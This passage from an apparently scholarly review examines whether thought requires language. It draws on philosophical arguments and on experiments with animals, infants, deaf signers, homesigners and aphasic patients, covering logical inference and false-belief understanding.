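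Brandom also holds that this knowledge belongs to a social practice. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he describes making an assertion as taking on a commitment. Others may ask what entitles the speaker to her claim, and they keep track of what else she must now accept. Brandom built on Sellars, who wrote in "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956) that when we call a state knowledge, we place it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say. Sellars concluded that all awareness of kinds and facts is "a linguistic affair". He did not deny that people have silent thoughts, but held that we understand them on the model of speech.

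The parrot example gives good reason to think that sorting things is not enough for having a concept. It gives much less reason to think that concepts need conversation, since a creature might use one piece of information to reach another without being able to defend the step to anyone. In one common experiment, an ape hears no rattle when a person shakes a cup, and reaches for a different cup. Brandom would say that the ape merely passes from one state to another, as the iron does, and that only a community's standards could make the step right or wrong. This is close to Davidson's worry about what makes a response a mistake, and the same answer is available. The standard may come from what an animal's inner states do for it and from the history of those states.

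Other experiments on inference also need careful interpretation. *Popperian Dogs*, a review of reasoning in dogs, describes how researchers trained squirrel monkeys on pairs of arbitrary stimuli, rewarding A over B, B over C, C over D, and D over E. When the monkeys saw B and D together for the first time, they almost always chose B, as if they had worked out that B ranks above D. Rewards alone should not have favoured either, because each had been rewarded in one pairing and not in the other. But B had also appeared beside A, which was always rewarded, so the monkeys may simply have come to like B more.

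### The generality constraint

Gareth Evans proposed a condition on thinking that doesn't mention language. According to his generality constraint, from *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), whoever can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G and that b is F. If a woman can think that the dog is hungry and that the baby is asleep, she must be able to think that the baby is hungry. Evans's reason was that she uses the same ability in every thought about the baby. Someone with ideas of ten individuals and ten properties can therefore think a hundred simple thoughts, though she may never actually think most of them.

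To test an animal, an experimenter needs evidence that the animal represents a as F and b as G, and then a new situation in which it matters that a is G. Dorothy Cheney, Robert Seyfarth and their colleagues did something like this with wild baboons in Botswana. They spliced together recordings so that a low-ranking female seemed to threaten a higher-ranking one, who screamed. The listening baboons knew both voices and both kinds of call, but this combination implied a reversal of rank. The listeners looked towards the loudspeaker for longer than when the calls fitted the females' ranks, and they reacted more strongly to reversals between families than to reversals within one.

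An animal that fails such a test may be unable to combine its ideas, or it may have no use for the combination. Elisabeth Camp addresses this problem in "Putting Thoughts to Work" (2009). She requires only that a thinker can form many combinations, not all of them, and can do so when the things in question are not present. An animal could meet both conditions without language, and could meet them to a greater or lesser degree. The second condition keeps what seems right in Dummett, and experiments can test whether animals meet it.

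In "The Generality Constraint and the Structure of Thought" (2012), Jacob Beck argues that some thinking definitely fails Evans's Generality Constraint. Many animals compare quantities using a rough sense of size, whose accuracy depends on the ratio between the quantities. A creature that relies on it might represent that 10 is less than 20 and that 11 is less than 22, but be unable to represent that 10 is less than 11, because 10 and 11 are too close. It has all the parts of the last thought but can't combine them. Beck concludes that these states are not conceptual. Human adults have the same rough sense, with the same limits when they cannot count. So the failure comes from how this system represents quantities, and an animal that fails the constraint with amounts might still satisfy it when thinking about its companions.

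### Keeping track of friends and enemies

Carruthers argues that apes' thoughts about their companions are made of parts that can be recombined. An ape keeps track of who is friends with whom, who has groomed whom lately and who has fallen out, and it can learn any of these things from a single event. He thinks this is nearly impossible to explain unless the ape has separate representations of individuals and of relations, so that it can change one and keep the other. In a group of thirty there are 870 possible facts of the form "x groomed y". An ape with a separate unstructured state for each fact would need 870 states for grooming and another 870 for fighting. It could represent the same facts with thirty symbols for individuals and one for each relation. Carruthers adapts this argument from what Terence Horgan and John Tienson called the tracking argument for Mentalese. He also applies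 a version of it to early humans, who had to learn about new animals and plants as they spread into unfamiliar habitats.

Camp agrees that such knowledge has structure but doubts that it has to be structured like a sentence. In "A Language of Baboon Thought?" (2009), she points out that a branching diagram, like a family tree, could represent a baboon hierarchy, in which daughters rank close to their mothers and whole families rank above or below one another. Moving one branch would update the rank of every animal on it, whereas a list of sentences would need many separate changes. Such a diagram can be accurate or inaccurate, and its parts can recur in new arrangements. But it has no obvious way to express either-or claims, such as that either Sylvia or her sister stole the fig.

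The tracking argument is therefore strong evidence that animals have more than unstructured reactions, but weaker evidence that they think in mental sentences. Diagrams differ from sentences most clearly with "not" and "or", where Bermúdez places the limit of thought without language.

### Thinking about thoughts

In *Thinking without Words* (2003), Bermúdez credits animals and infants with beliefs that have definite contents and explain their behavior, but he denies that they can think about thoughts. He argues that to ask whether one thought supports another, a person has to examine the thought, so it must take a form she can be aware of. Images do not show how a thought is put together or what follows from it. Sentences of Mentalese would show this, but if they exist, nobody can consciously inspect them. He concludes that thinking about thoughts requires sentences of a public language.

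Bermúdez then extends the argument to logic. He holds that someone who thinks "the food is in this cup or in that one" is thinking about two thoughts and judging that at least one of them is true. If so, a creature that can't think about thoughts can't have thoughts that involve "or". Anyone who believes in Mentalese will reject this step, because an inner symbol for "or" could control what a creature infers without the creature thinking about the symbol or the thoughts it joins. Bermúdez can reply that the creature's brain would conform to logic without the creature understanding it, but the disagreement is then partly about what to call reasoning.

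His positive account matters more for the experiments. He suggests that animals can do without "not" by using pairs of contraries such as "present" and "absent". Suppose an animal expects gazelles to be absent from a waterhole whenever a lion is there. It sees gazelles drinking and concludes that the lion is absent. It has used a causal link and a pair of contraries to reach this conclusion, without thinking that another thought is false.

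Some philosophers make a related claim about reflection, that only a language user can notice that a source of evidence has become unreliable and discount it. Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025), in *Nonverbal Rationality?*, tested this with 36 two-year-olds, 39 dogs and 21 pigs. Each watched two informants on screens. Only one informant reliably indicated where a reward was, and the two then switched roles twice. All three groups responded to the unreliability to different degrees, but not selectively. This does not show that they weighed each informant's record, and the two-year-olds already had some language.

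### Ruling out the empty cup

Most experiments on logic without language concern the disjunctive syllogism: A or B; not A; therefore B. In a task that the psychologist Josep Call devised in 2004, an experimenter hides a reward in one of two cups and reveals that one is empty. Some individuals of many species, including apes, monkeys, dogs, ravens and parrots, then choose the other cup. Mody and Carey (2016), in *The emergence of reasoning by the disjunctive syllogism in early childhood*, found that 23-month-olds do so too, on 78.5% of trials.

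As they explain, an animal can succeed without understanding "or". It might simply avoid the empty cup and go to whatever is left. Or it might think that the food may be in A and, separately, that it may be in B, and then rule out A. It would still regard B as only a possible location, whereas someone who had reasoned through the syllogism would be sure of B.

Mody and Carey separated these explanations by using two pairs of cups. The experimenter hid one sticker in each pair, and a second adult then picked a cup that turned out to be empty. The other cup in that pair must then hold a sticker, while each cup in the other pair has only an even chance of holding one. A child who merely avoids the empty cup should choose the certain cup a third of the time. The training trials used only three cups, a pair and a single one, and the children could see a sticker go into the single cup.

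| Age | Chose the certain cup in training | Chose it when they had to eliminate a cup |
|---|---|---|
| 2½ | 47% | 36% |
| 3 | 60% | 58% |
| 4 | 71% | 64% |
| 5 | 72% | 76% |

The children almost never chose the empty cup. From the age of three, they picked the certain one more often than chance, and Mody and Carey concluded that these children used the syllogism while the 2½-year-olds did not. Four cups may have been too many for the youngest to remember, though children of that age had also failed an easier task with three tubes. After looking into two tubes and finding them empty, they chose the third without looking on only 5% of trials. Mody and Carey note that children begin to say "or" at about three, roughly a year after "and". This timing is consistent with the view that language supplies the concept, but memory and attention also improve a great deal at that age.

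Later work suggests that the three-year-olds may be less logical than they seemed. Leahy and Carey, in *The Acquisition of Modal Concepts*, question whether young children can mark something as merely possible. They propose that a child may instead guess one hiding place for each sticker and treat the guess as fact. If the cup she guessed turns out to be empty, she moves that guess to the other cup in the pair. She then has one cup in mind on each side and no reason to prefer either, so she should choose the certain cup half the time, whether there are three cups or four. Carey has since reported that 2½-year-olds do this in many replications, and so do about 80% of three-year-olds, while the rest always choose the certain cup. Such a group of three-year-olds would choose it 60% of the time on average, which is close to the 58% in the table. The average may therefore combine a few children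 who reason with many who guess. However, *Three-Year-Old Children Can Reason via Disjunctive Syllogism*, a recent preprint, reports two further experiments in support of the original conclusion.

### Apes, baboons and a parrot

The four-cup task has given mixed results with animals, as Jones and Call (2025) describe in *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task*. When the first cup was empty, the chimpanzees that Jan Engelmann and colleagues tested chose its partner on 48% of trials, about as often as Leahy and Carey's guesser would. When the first cup held food, which meant its partner was empty, they chose from the other pair on 85% of trials, compared with 67% expected by chance. Engelmann's team suggested that the chimpanzees treat the two cups as connected and adjust their estimate of how likely each is to hold food, without becoming certain. Baboons showed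 a different pattern. Of the nine that Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues tested, four passed the preliminary tests, and three of those reliably chose the partner of an empty cup. After finding food, however, they chose at random.

Jones and Call tested nineteen apes of four species. As a group, the apes adjusted their choices only slightly to what the first cup contained, switching pairs on 60% of trials after an empty cup and 69% after a baited one. But one young orangutan, when she could make both choices herself, switched on 8% of trials after an empty cup and 90% after finding food. She had done well from the first session.

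She might have been following the rule "switch after a win, stay after a loss", which gives the right answer without reasoning. So Jones and Call retested the best apes with some trials in which both pieces of food went into the same pair. An ape that understood the situation should then stay after a win. The orangutan and the best gorilla always started with the right pair, but sometimes left it after finding food, as the rule predicts. When the two kinds of trial were mixed, the apes' choices on the ordinary trials no longer depended on what the first cup had held. Jones and Call infer that the four-cup task is beyond great apes, but they allow that the mixture may have overloaded the animals, or that over many sessions with small rewards the apes had come to follow a rule instead of reasoning.

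An earlier experiment of theirs gives better evidence that chimpanzees connect the two possibilities. A chimpanzee chose one of two cups, and the experimenter kept that cup closed but showed what was in the other. The chimpanzee could then keep its cup or exchange it for a piece of food half the size of the hidden one. It took the smaller piece more often if the food had been in the rejected cup. Avoiding an empty cup can't explain this, because the experimenter had taken the rejected cup away. But a chimpanzee could do this by adjusting probabilities, without a strict deduction.

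The best performance by a single animal came from Griffin, a Grey parrot that passed the four-cup task in *Logical reasoning by a Grey parrot?* (2019), by Pepperberg, Gray and colleagues, including Mody and Carey. Griffin had spent years learning English labels for objects and colours, so he is not a clear example of a mind without words. But he had nothing like English grammar, and it is unclear how a bird could learn the concept "or" from labels for corks and colours.

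### What infants expect to see

Infants who have barely begun to speak provide a more direct test. In *Precursors of logical reasoning in preverbal human infants*, Cesana-Arlotti, Martín and colleagues (2018) showed animated scenes to 12- and 19-month-olds. Two objects with identical tops, such as a dinosaur and a flower, went behind a screen. A cup scooped up one of them so that only its top showed. The screen then dropped to reveal the dinosaur, which meant the flower had to be in the cup. Both age groups looked longer on average when the cup revealed a second dinosaur instead of the flower. The 12-month-olds looked for 7.6 seconds at the dinosaur and 6.2 at the flower, and the 19-month-olds for 10.5 and 7.7.

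The infants might have reacted only to seeing the same thing twice, so in another version an object came out from behind the screen and went back, and the cup stayed closed. Only the same object coming out again would then fit the inference, and this time the infants looked longer when the other one came out. Their eyes also gave some sign of when they worked out the answer. When they could first tell what was in the cup, their pupils widened more than those of infants who had known all along. They also shifted their gaze from the visible object to the cup on 71% of trials, compared with 50%. Adults watching similar scenes reacted in much the same way, but faster.

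Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues considered the alternative that infants settle on the most likely possibility and try the next if it fails. They reply that this already requires the infant to represent a set of alternatives, and that a logical inference is the simpler hypothesis. Carey proposes an even simpler explanation. Infants are known to keep a small "file" in working memory for each hidden object. An infant who has files for a snake and a ball, and sees the snake come out, can match the snake to its file, which leaves the ball's file to match to the object in the cup. She doesn't have to think that the cup holds one or the other, or that the object in it is not the snake. Carey argues that completing this match would also explain the infants' pupil responses and glances.

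Her proposal fits what infants do when they have to search. *The development of reasoning by exclusion in infancy* (Feiman, Mody and Carey, 2022) reports five studies, which found that 17-month-olds can work out which of two cups holds a toy, while 15-month-olds choose the empty cup half the time. Control experiments suggested that the younger infants wanted the toy and hadn't forgotten it. In other work, 14-month-olds learned that someone wanted a ball when she always reached for it, but did not learn that she was avoiding it when she always reached for something else. French and Hungarian children understand words for "no" and "not" by about 17 or 18 months. Carey concludes that only infants younger than that count as prelinguistic, and that none of their successes so far requires a concept of negation or disjunction.

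Further experiments make the infants' inferences look more general. In *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world*, Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues found that infants who had worked out which object was hidden used the answer to learn what a person prefers. This shows that infants can use the result for something else, but not how they reached it, because a leftover file could supply the same information.

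*A Continuity in Logical Development* (Cesana-Arlotti and Halberda, 2024) looked for signs that people consider the alternative they reject. When an adult hears "point at the dax" while looking at an unfamiliar object, she tends to glance at the familiar ball beside it and back again before pointing, as if to rule the ball out. Toddlers aged between about two and three did the same when learning words, learning what animals like to do, and finding the winner of a race. Someone who only matches new words to new things has no reason to check the ball. But these toddlers could all follow spoken instructions, so the pattern is better evidence about how general their reasoning is than about whether it needs language. The research described in The Sector's *Toddlers learn to reason logically before they learn to speak* (2023) has a similar problem. The lead researcher, Kinga Bohus, found the same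 double-checking in monolingual and bilingual 19-month-olds and took this to confirm that the reasoning doesn't depend on linguistic knowledge. But both groups knew some language, and the task was to find what a word referred to.

If infants have the concept of disjunction, it is odd that children take so long to learn the word "or". *Logical thought and logical words* (2026) notes that infants succeed with visual scenes, while preschoolers still have an unsteady grasp of logical words. Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues answer that "or" has a complicated meaning, which is seldom clear from what a child hears. This is plausible, but it also means that late learning of the word is weak evidence of when the concept appears.

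### One language of thought or several

In *The best game in town*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) use evidence of this kind in the most ambitious recent defence of the language of thought. They draw it from areas where natural language seems to matter least: vision, the minds of animals and infants, and the quick judgements adults make without deliberating.

They list six properties of a language of thought, since structure alone doesn't distinguish it from maps and images. Its representations have separate parts, so a thinker can drop "square" from "pink square object" and leave the rest intact. Roles are independent of what fills them, so John can be the one who loves in one thought and the one loved in another. It applies predicates to subjects, giving something true or false. It contains logical symbols such as NOT and OR. A thinker can draw inferences from its representations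 automatically, without natural language. Its representations can also stand for abstract categories, such as bottles in general rather than a particular shape of bottle.

Few of these properties, and perhaps none, are strictly necessary for a language of thought. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues predict that they will tend to occur together, and suspect that different species, or even a single mind, may have several languages of thought that share only some of them. This is a sensible response to the animal evidence, since it allows a baboon's thoughts to have separable parts and roles without every logical symbol. It also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a system that lacks one property can still count as having a language of thought. The view is testable because it predicts that the properties cluster.

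Carey accepts that perception and visual memory have some of the six properties, but she doubts that anyone has shown predicates applied to subjects, or logical symbols, in a mind without language. The cup experiments mostly support her caution about logical symbols, since guessing, probability or object files can explain nearly all of the results. But they don't support the stronger claim that language creates these concepts, because an animal may fail with four cups for lack of memory rather than lack of logic.

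The experiments also test only a small part of logic. According to *Higher-Order Logical Reasoning in Preschool Children*, which surveys the infant and animal findings more favourably than Carey does, the findings concern propositional logic, the most basic kind, which deals with "not" and "or". Davidson gave the hope that everyone is loved by someone as an example of a thought that is hard to attribute to a creature without speech. That thought requires the concepts "every" and "some", and a parrot could always choose the right cup without having either.

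## Is language needed to understand that others hold false beliefs?

Davidson's critics left psychologists the question of whether a person needs language to recognise that somebody else is wrong. Psychologists have studied it since the 1980s as part of theory of mind, the ability to understand what other people think, want and feel. Language seems to matter more here than it did in the experiments with cups, and the most striking evidence comes from deaf people who grew up with little or no language.

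### The false-belief task

The best-known version is a story about two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was at first, to check that the child followed the story. A child passes by answering these control questions correctly and saying that Sally will look in the basket. Three-year-olds usually say the box, and most children pass at four or five.

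Sally's belief has to be false because a child could predict what she would do with a true one without thinking about Sally. If Sally had watched Anne move the marble, she would look in the box, and a child who just said where the marble was would be right. Another common version of the test uses a sweet packet that turns out to contain pencils, and the child has to say what a friend who hasn't looked inside will think is in it.

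A child who has trouble with language might fail these tasks only because she doesn't follow the story or the question, so researchers also use versions with very few words. De Villiers and de Villiers (2025), in *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, describe one in which a boy is fishing and his rod is bending. The child lifts a flap and sees that the boy has hooked a boot, which he can't see. She then chooses a picture to go in the thought bubble above his head, and the right answer is a fish.

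They divide the task into two parts. The child must represent a content she knows to be false, and she must hold back the answer that fits what she knows. The ability to hold back a tempting response, called inhibitory control, improves a great deal at about the age when children begin to pass the task. Language might help with the first part even if it doesn't help with the second.

### A format for false contents

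Jill de Villiers has long argued that children need complement clauses for that first part. "Miriam relaxed after she baked the bread" can be true only if Miriam baked the bread, but "Miriam said that she baked the bread" can be true even if she bought it. A complement clause lets a speaker put a false content inside a true report. Other resources do this badly. Calling Miriam's friend "deluded" conveys that he is wrong but not what he thinks, so it doesn't help to predict what he will do. A picture of Miriam baking needs something added before it can stand for a mistake. On this hypothesis, a child who has mastered complement clauses can represent Sally's belief that the marble is in the basket, keep it separate from the fact that the marble is in the box, and work out where Sally will go.

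How could a child learn what such sentences mean without already understanding false beliefs? De Villiers answers that children learn the construction from verbs of speech. If a girl's brother says he has fed the dog and the bowl is empty, she can hear what he said and see that it isn't true, but she can't hear what he thinks. Once she has learned the construction with "say", she can use it with "think". Experimenters test children's command of it with short stories. In one, a woman says she has found her slipper, but it is really a mouse. When asked what the woman said she found, three-year-olds consistently answer "a mouse", even though the experimenter has just told them she said it was her slipper.

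German can be used to test whether the grammar alone matters, because its verb for "want" also takes a that-clause. Josef Perner and colleagues reported in 2003 that German-speaking children understand sentences of the form "Mother wants that Andreas goes to bed" well before they pass false-belief tasks. De Villiers can reply that the clause after "wants" doesn't say how anybody takes the world to be, so it can't be false in the relevant way. English-speaking three-year-olds show a similar contrast. If Anna told a boy to play in the garden and he went to sleep instead, they correctly report what she told him to do, but if she said that he was playing when he was asleep, they report her as saying that he was asleep. The reply is reasonable, but it moves the hypothesis away from grammar, because the child now has to learn that a clause can give the content of a mistaken claim, and a child who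 grasps that already understands a good deal about being wrong.

Carruthers distinguishes this hypothesis from a weaker one. The strong claim is that people need that-clauses to have the idea that a belief can be false. The weak claim is that people can have this idea without them, but need language to represent the content of some of the beliefs they attribute. For example, if nobody can think that the toy is to the left of the blue wall without a sentence, then nobody can attribute that thought to someone else without one. The thought that a marble is in a basket is much simpler, so the weak claim allows a person without grammar to pass the standard task, while the strong claim doesn't. Carruthers accepts the weak claim and thinks the strong one is probably false.

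*Role of Two Types of Syntactic Embedding in Belief Attribution in Adults* (Burnel, Perrone-Bertolotti and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes an "emergence" account, on which grammar helps the ability to understand false beliefs develop, from a "reasoning" account, on which people rely on grammar throughout life. Studies of children can support either account, since a child who needs language to reason about beliefs would also need it to learn how to do so.

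### Which part of language predicts success?

Children with better language do better on false-belief tasks. In a 2007 meta-analysis of 104 studies and nearly 9,000 children under seven, Karen Milligan, Janet Astington and Lisa Dack found a moderate to large relation between the two, which remained when they controlled for age. Early language also predicted later false-belief understanding better than early false-belief understanding predicted later language. Scores on tests of complement clauses accounted for 44% of the variation in false-belief scores, compared with 29% for syntax in general and 12% for the number of words a child understands, although relatively few studies had tested complements.

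A later meta-analysis by Jeffrey Farrar and colleagues gave less support to de Villiers. In ten of the 18 studies that measured both complements and general language, general language was the better explanation. Six of those ten involved children learning Cantonese or Korean. Cantonese has almost no words or endings to mark a complement clause, and children learning it do badly on complement tests even at six, so they do not seem to master the construction before they understand false beliefs. The evidence from Mandarin is mixed. Guo, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Relationship between different types of complement syntax and false belief*, tested 30 autistic children and 30 typically developing children with similar vocabularies. Understanding sentences with *yiwei*, a verb that means "falsely think", predicted the autistic children's performance on both verbal and nonverbal tasks. In the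 typically developing children it predicted performance only on the verbal task, as one would expect if they had some other way of understanding the nonverbal stories.

To find out which ability comes first, researchers have to follow the same children over time. When de Villiers and Jennie Pyers tested 28 preschoolers four times in a year, they expected children to understand false beliefs before they mastered complement clauses, but found the opposite. In a much larger 2025 study, de Villiers and de Villiers followed 258 children, most of them from low-income families in Texas and Florida, from the beginning to the end of a preschool year. The children's average age rose from 4.6 to 5.1, and their average score on 14 false-belief questions rose from about 6 to about 9. The children also took tests of vocabulary, grammar and complement clauses, and played a game in which they had to obey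 a nice bird and ignore a naughty dragon.

At the end of the year, language added 12.7% to what age, sex, teaching and earlier false-belief scores already explained, while inhibitory control added less than 1%. Complements were the best predictor among the language tests, with a standardised coefficient of 0.31, followed by vocabulary with 0.20. Other grammar contributed nothing. De Villiers and de Villiers conclude that vocabulary and inhibitory control help children begin to understand false beliefs, and that complements matter most after that.

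But these coefficients relate two abilities measured at the same time, so they can't show that one produced the other. The tests from the beginning of the year are better evidence of direction, and there vocabulary predicted later false-belief scores better than complements did (0.26 versus 0.14). In the same study, researchers had randomly assigned the preschools to their usual teaching or to a richer curriculum, which included many books and much talk about feelings but wasn't designed to teach complement clauses. Children with the richer curriculum averaged 9.3 on the false-belief questions, and the others averaged 7.6.

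Training experiments test the hypothesis more directly. In 2003 Courtney Hale and Helen Tager-Flusberg taught one group of preschoolers to answer questions about what characters said when the characters' statements were false, and the children improved on false-belief tasks as well as on complements. Training on relative clauses, such as "the boy who has red hair", had no such effect. This is the best evidence that practice with complements can help. However, another group practised false-belief tasks and improved on them without getting better at complements. If these children came to understand false beliefs, rather than just learning the right answers, they did so without first mastering that grammar.

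Heidemarie Lohmann and Michael Tomasello reported a similar result in the same year. They showed 138 German three-year-olds deceptive objects, such as a pen that looked like a flower. Talking about the objects helped the children pass later false-belief tests, even when the experimenter avoided complement clauses. Practising complement clauses without the deception also helped, and combining the two helped most. Children who handled the same objects with hardly any talk made no progress, so seeing that things are not what they seem was not enough for these children.

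### Deaf children

Most deaf children have hearing parents who don't sign, so many have little language in their first years. Deaf children of deaf parents learn a sign language from birth, much as hearing children learn speech. If deafness itself made it hard to understand that others hold false beliefs, both groups should have difficulty.

Meristo and Surian (2025), in *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, review three decades of research comparing deaf children who learned to sign late with native signers. In one early study, Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal gave three false-belief tasks to 34 late signers, aged about nine on average. The late signers passed an average of 1.4 tasks, compared with 2.7 for 11 deaf native signers and 2.5 for hearing children half the late signers' age. The two deaf groups did not differ in nonverbal intelligence.

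The late signers might only have had trouble understanding the questions. Brenda Schick, the de Villierses and Robert Hoffmeister tested this in 2007 with 176 deaf children between about four and eight, using some tasks that needed very little language. Deaf children of hearing parents did worse than hearing children even on those tasks, whether they used sign or speech, while deaf children of deaf parents did as well as hearing children. Children's vocabulary and their grasp of complement clauses each predicted success independently of the other. This suggests that language helps with more than understanding the questions, since it still mattered when the tasks used few words.

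A study of native signers in Estonia complicates the emphasis on grammar. Marek Meristo and colleagues gave eight theory-of-mind tests to children who had signed from birth and were about twelve years old on average. Those whose schools taught in both sign and speech scored 6.6, the same as hearing children, while those whose schools taught through speech and lip-reading scored 4.5. Teachers had judged both groups fluent in sign, so the lower scores probably reflect a lack of conversation during school days spent lip-reading, not a missing grammatical construction. However, the two groups contained only 11 and 13 children, who had not been assigned to their schools at random.

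There is some evidence that deaf and hearing children differ in tracking false beliefs before complement clauses could matter. Meristo's team showed ten deaf and ten hearing toddlers, all about two years old, a cartoon in which a cat chased a mouse through a forked tunnel. When the mouse changed its hiding place while the cat was away, all ten hearing toddlers looked first at the exit where the cat should expect the mouse, and none of the deaf toddlers did. When the cat had seen everything, eight in each group looked at the right exit. Hearing two-year-olds have heard a lot of conversation but don't yet command complement clauses, so early conversation would explain this difference better than grammar. However, the result is surprisingly clean for a sample of twenty children, and all the studies of this kind with deaf children come from the same researchers.

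False-belief tasks may also understate what a child knows. Peterson and Henry Wellman found that deaf children of hearing parents could often explain well why someone had acted on a mistaken belief, even though they failed to predict such actions in the standard tasks. Meristo and Surian add that these children communicate readily and form friendships, even though they score about as low as autistic children do.

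### Adults without a full language

A delay in childhood might disappear with experience, so adults who never had much language provide a stronger test. Nicaragua has several groups of them. Deaf people there had no shared sign language until the late 1970s, when a school for special education in Managua expanded and its deaf pupils began to create one. This first cohort had only one another to learn from, but the children who arrived later learned from them and made the language richer.

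Pyers and Ann Senghas compared the two cohorts in a 2009 study. They tested false-belief understanding with a task that used few words, and they recorded how the signers described films about people with mistaken beliefs. Signers of the first cohort, by then adults, used few signs for mental states and often failed the false-belief task. The second cohort was younger but used more of these signs and did better. Over the next two years, some of the older signers picked up more mental-state signs, and their false-belief scores improved. The younger cohort's better performance is hard to explain by maturity or general social experience, because the older signers had more of both.

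Gary Morgan and Judy Kegl found a comparable difference between Nicaraguans who learned to sign before age ten and others who learned after twelve. Ten of the eleven early learners passed a thought-bubble task, but only four of the eleven late learners did. Even the late learners mentioned various mental states when they retold a cartoon, but they often left out ignorance and deception.

Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tested four homesigners, deaf people who have learned no spoken or signed language and communicate with hearing relatives through a system of gestures they have largely made up themselves. The four were between 26 and 35, worked and socialised normally, and had almost no schooling. Gagne and Coppola compared them with six signers of the first cohort and with eight hearing Spanish speakers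 who also had little or no schooling.

The false-belief test gave participants an experience instead of telling them a story. Each participant saw plates with one, two and four cookies and chose the best. Everyone took the plate with four, tried one and found that those cookies were fake. When asked again, everyone chose the two real cookies. Then another person who had not seen any of this came in, and the participant earned money by predicting which plate the newcomer would choose. A second test used a matchbox containing a key. The participant had to predict whether the newcomer would match it with something to light, such as a candle, or with a padlock.

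| Group | First contact with a language | Passed with the cookies | Passed with the matchbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | None | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| First-cohort signers | Age 2 to 5 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Unschooled Spanish speakers | Birth | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The homesigners predicted that the newcomer would do what they would now have done themselves, which was to choose the two real cookies and match the box with the padlock, so their answers weren't random. They did well on related tasks. All of them could tell what someone across the table saw on the other side of a card, and they knew that an instant photograph of a duck would still show the duck after the experimenter had put a truck in its place. The photograph task resembles a false-belief task, but the photograph correctly shows what was on the chair earlier, whereas the newcomer is mistaken about what is on the plate now.

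Gagne and Coppola conclude that a lifetime of watching people doesn't lead to an understanding of false beliefs without a shared language. The Spanish speakers' results make this less certain. They had a full language from birth, yet at least half of them failed each test, so failure can't by itself show that someone doesn't understand false belief. If the homesigners had the same chance of passing as the Spanish speakers, all four would still fail the cookie test about 6% of the time and the matchbox test about 15% of the time. Pyers had also tested five of the six first-cohort signers about ten years earlier, and they had made no progress since, which is hard to reconcile with the improvement that she and Senghas reported over two years. The case for language therefore rests on the Nicaraguan and deaf studies together, which support the same conclusion using different tasks, and not on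 the four homesigners.

### Infants and apes

Other research suggests that children might understand false beliefs long before they can talk about them. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds expect people to act on false beliefs. As *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* explains, the infants saw an actor leave a toy in one place and then saw the toy move while she wasn't watching. They looked longer when she searched in the new place than when she searched where she had left it. Two years later, in *Action Anticipation Through Attribution of False Belief by 2-Year-Olds*, Southgate, Senju and Csibra used an eye-tracker to see where 25-month-olds looked before an actor reached for a ball. Most of them looked towards the place where she wrongly thought it was. If infants understand false beliefs at these ages, that understanding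 can't come from complement clauses.

Other researchers have had trouble repeating these findings. The eye-tracking study tested only 20 children, and *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, in which two of the original authors took part, did not reproduce its result. ManyBabies, an international group of infancy laboratories, then ran a much larger project on the simpler question of whether toddlers' looks depend on whether an actor knows where something went. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025) reports that the 703 adults clearly distinguished knowledge from ignorance, but the results for 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months were less conclusive. Even a clear success would not have shown that toddlers attribute false beliefs, because they might expect an ignorant person to search in no particular place.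 The project also doesn't directly test Onishi and Baillargeon's method, because it measured where toddlers look in advance, not how long they look at a surprising event. Attempts to repeat that method have also given mixed results.

Even if the effects are real, infants might be doing something simpler than attributing a belief. They may have learned that people look for things where they last saw them. Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill suggest that infants "register" the link between a person, an object and a place, without representing how the person thinks of the object. Such an infant could anticipate that someone will look in the wrong box, but not that someone will mistake a pen for a flower.

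Apes are a useful comparison because they never learn a grammar. Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues (2016) showed about forty chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans films of a man chasing a figure in an ape costume. The man saw the figure hide in one of two haystacks, then left. While he was out of sight, the figure ran away. When he came back to search, most of the apes that looked at either haystack looked first at the one where he should have expected to find the figure. They couldn't have done this just by looking at where the figure was, since it had gone.

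The rule that people search where they last saw something would still explain this, but in 2019 the same group made that explanation harder to accept. They gave some apes an opaque screen and others a screen that looked identical from a distance but was transparent from close up. All the apes then watched a film in which a man stood behind such a screen while someone moved an object. Only the apes whose own screen had been opaque expected him to search in the old place. They seem to have used their own experience to work out what he could see. Someone could still say that the apes attribute seeing but not believing, and in earlier experiments apes had usually failed when they had to use another's false belief to find food. But if the results hold up, some sensitivity to what a mistaken agent will do does not require language.

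### Adults who lose their language or can't use it

If an adult who has lost grammar can still pass false-belief tasks, then understanding false beliefs doesn't depend on grammar once that understanding has developed. The psychologist Rosemary Varley studied such a man. According to Carruthers, he could neither produce nor understand sentences, had lost words such as "belief" and "wants", and spoke almost entirely in nouns. He passed the standard false-belief and deception tasks, which Varley explained to him with nouns and mime. She and her colleagues later reported that a second man with severe agrammatic aphasia, the loss of grammar through brain damage, also passed. In 2006 Apperly and others described PH, a stroke patient with severely impaired grammar who did well on nonverbal tasks, including some that required him to work out what one person thinks another person thinks.

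A group study seems to conflict with these cases. *Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia* compared healthy people with 14 patients whose disease gradually destroys their grammar. The patients watched silent films about people with false beliefs and judged whether the endings were appropriate. They were less accurate than the healthy group, and their ability to repeat sentences was the best predictor of their accuracy. But a degenerative disease can damage several abilities together, and the patients' memory and attention scores also predicted their accuracy. They may have failed because they had lost something besides grammar, so the study doesn't refute the evidence that a person can pass such tests without it.

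Varley's patient may still have used some language. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* points out that people with agrammatic aphasia can usually still match words to pictures and may keep some inner speech. Perhaps he reached the answer by thinking "Sally, marble, basket." But that wouldn't help the complement hypothesis, because a string of nouns can't embed a false claim in a true report.

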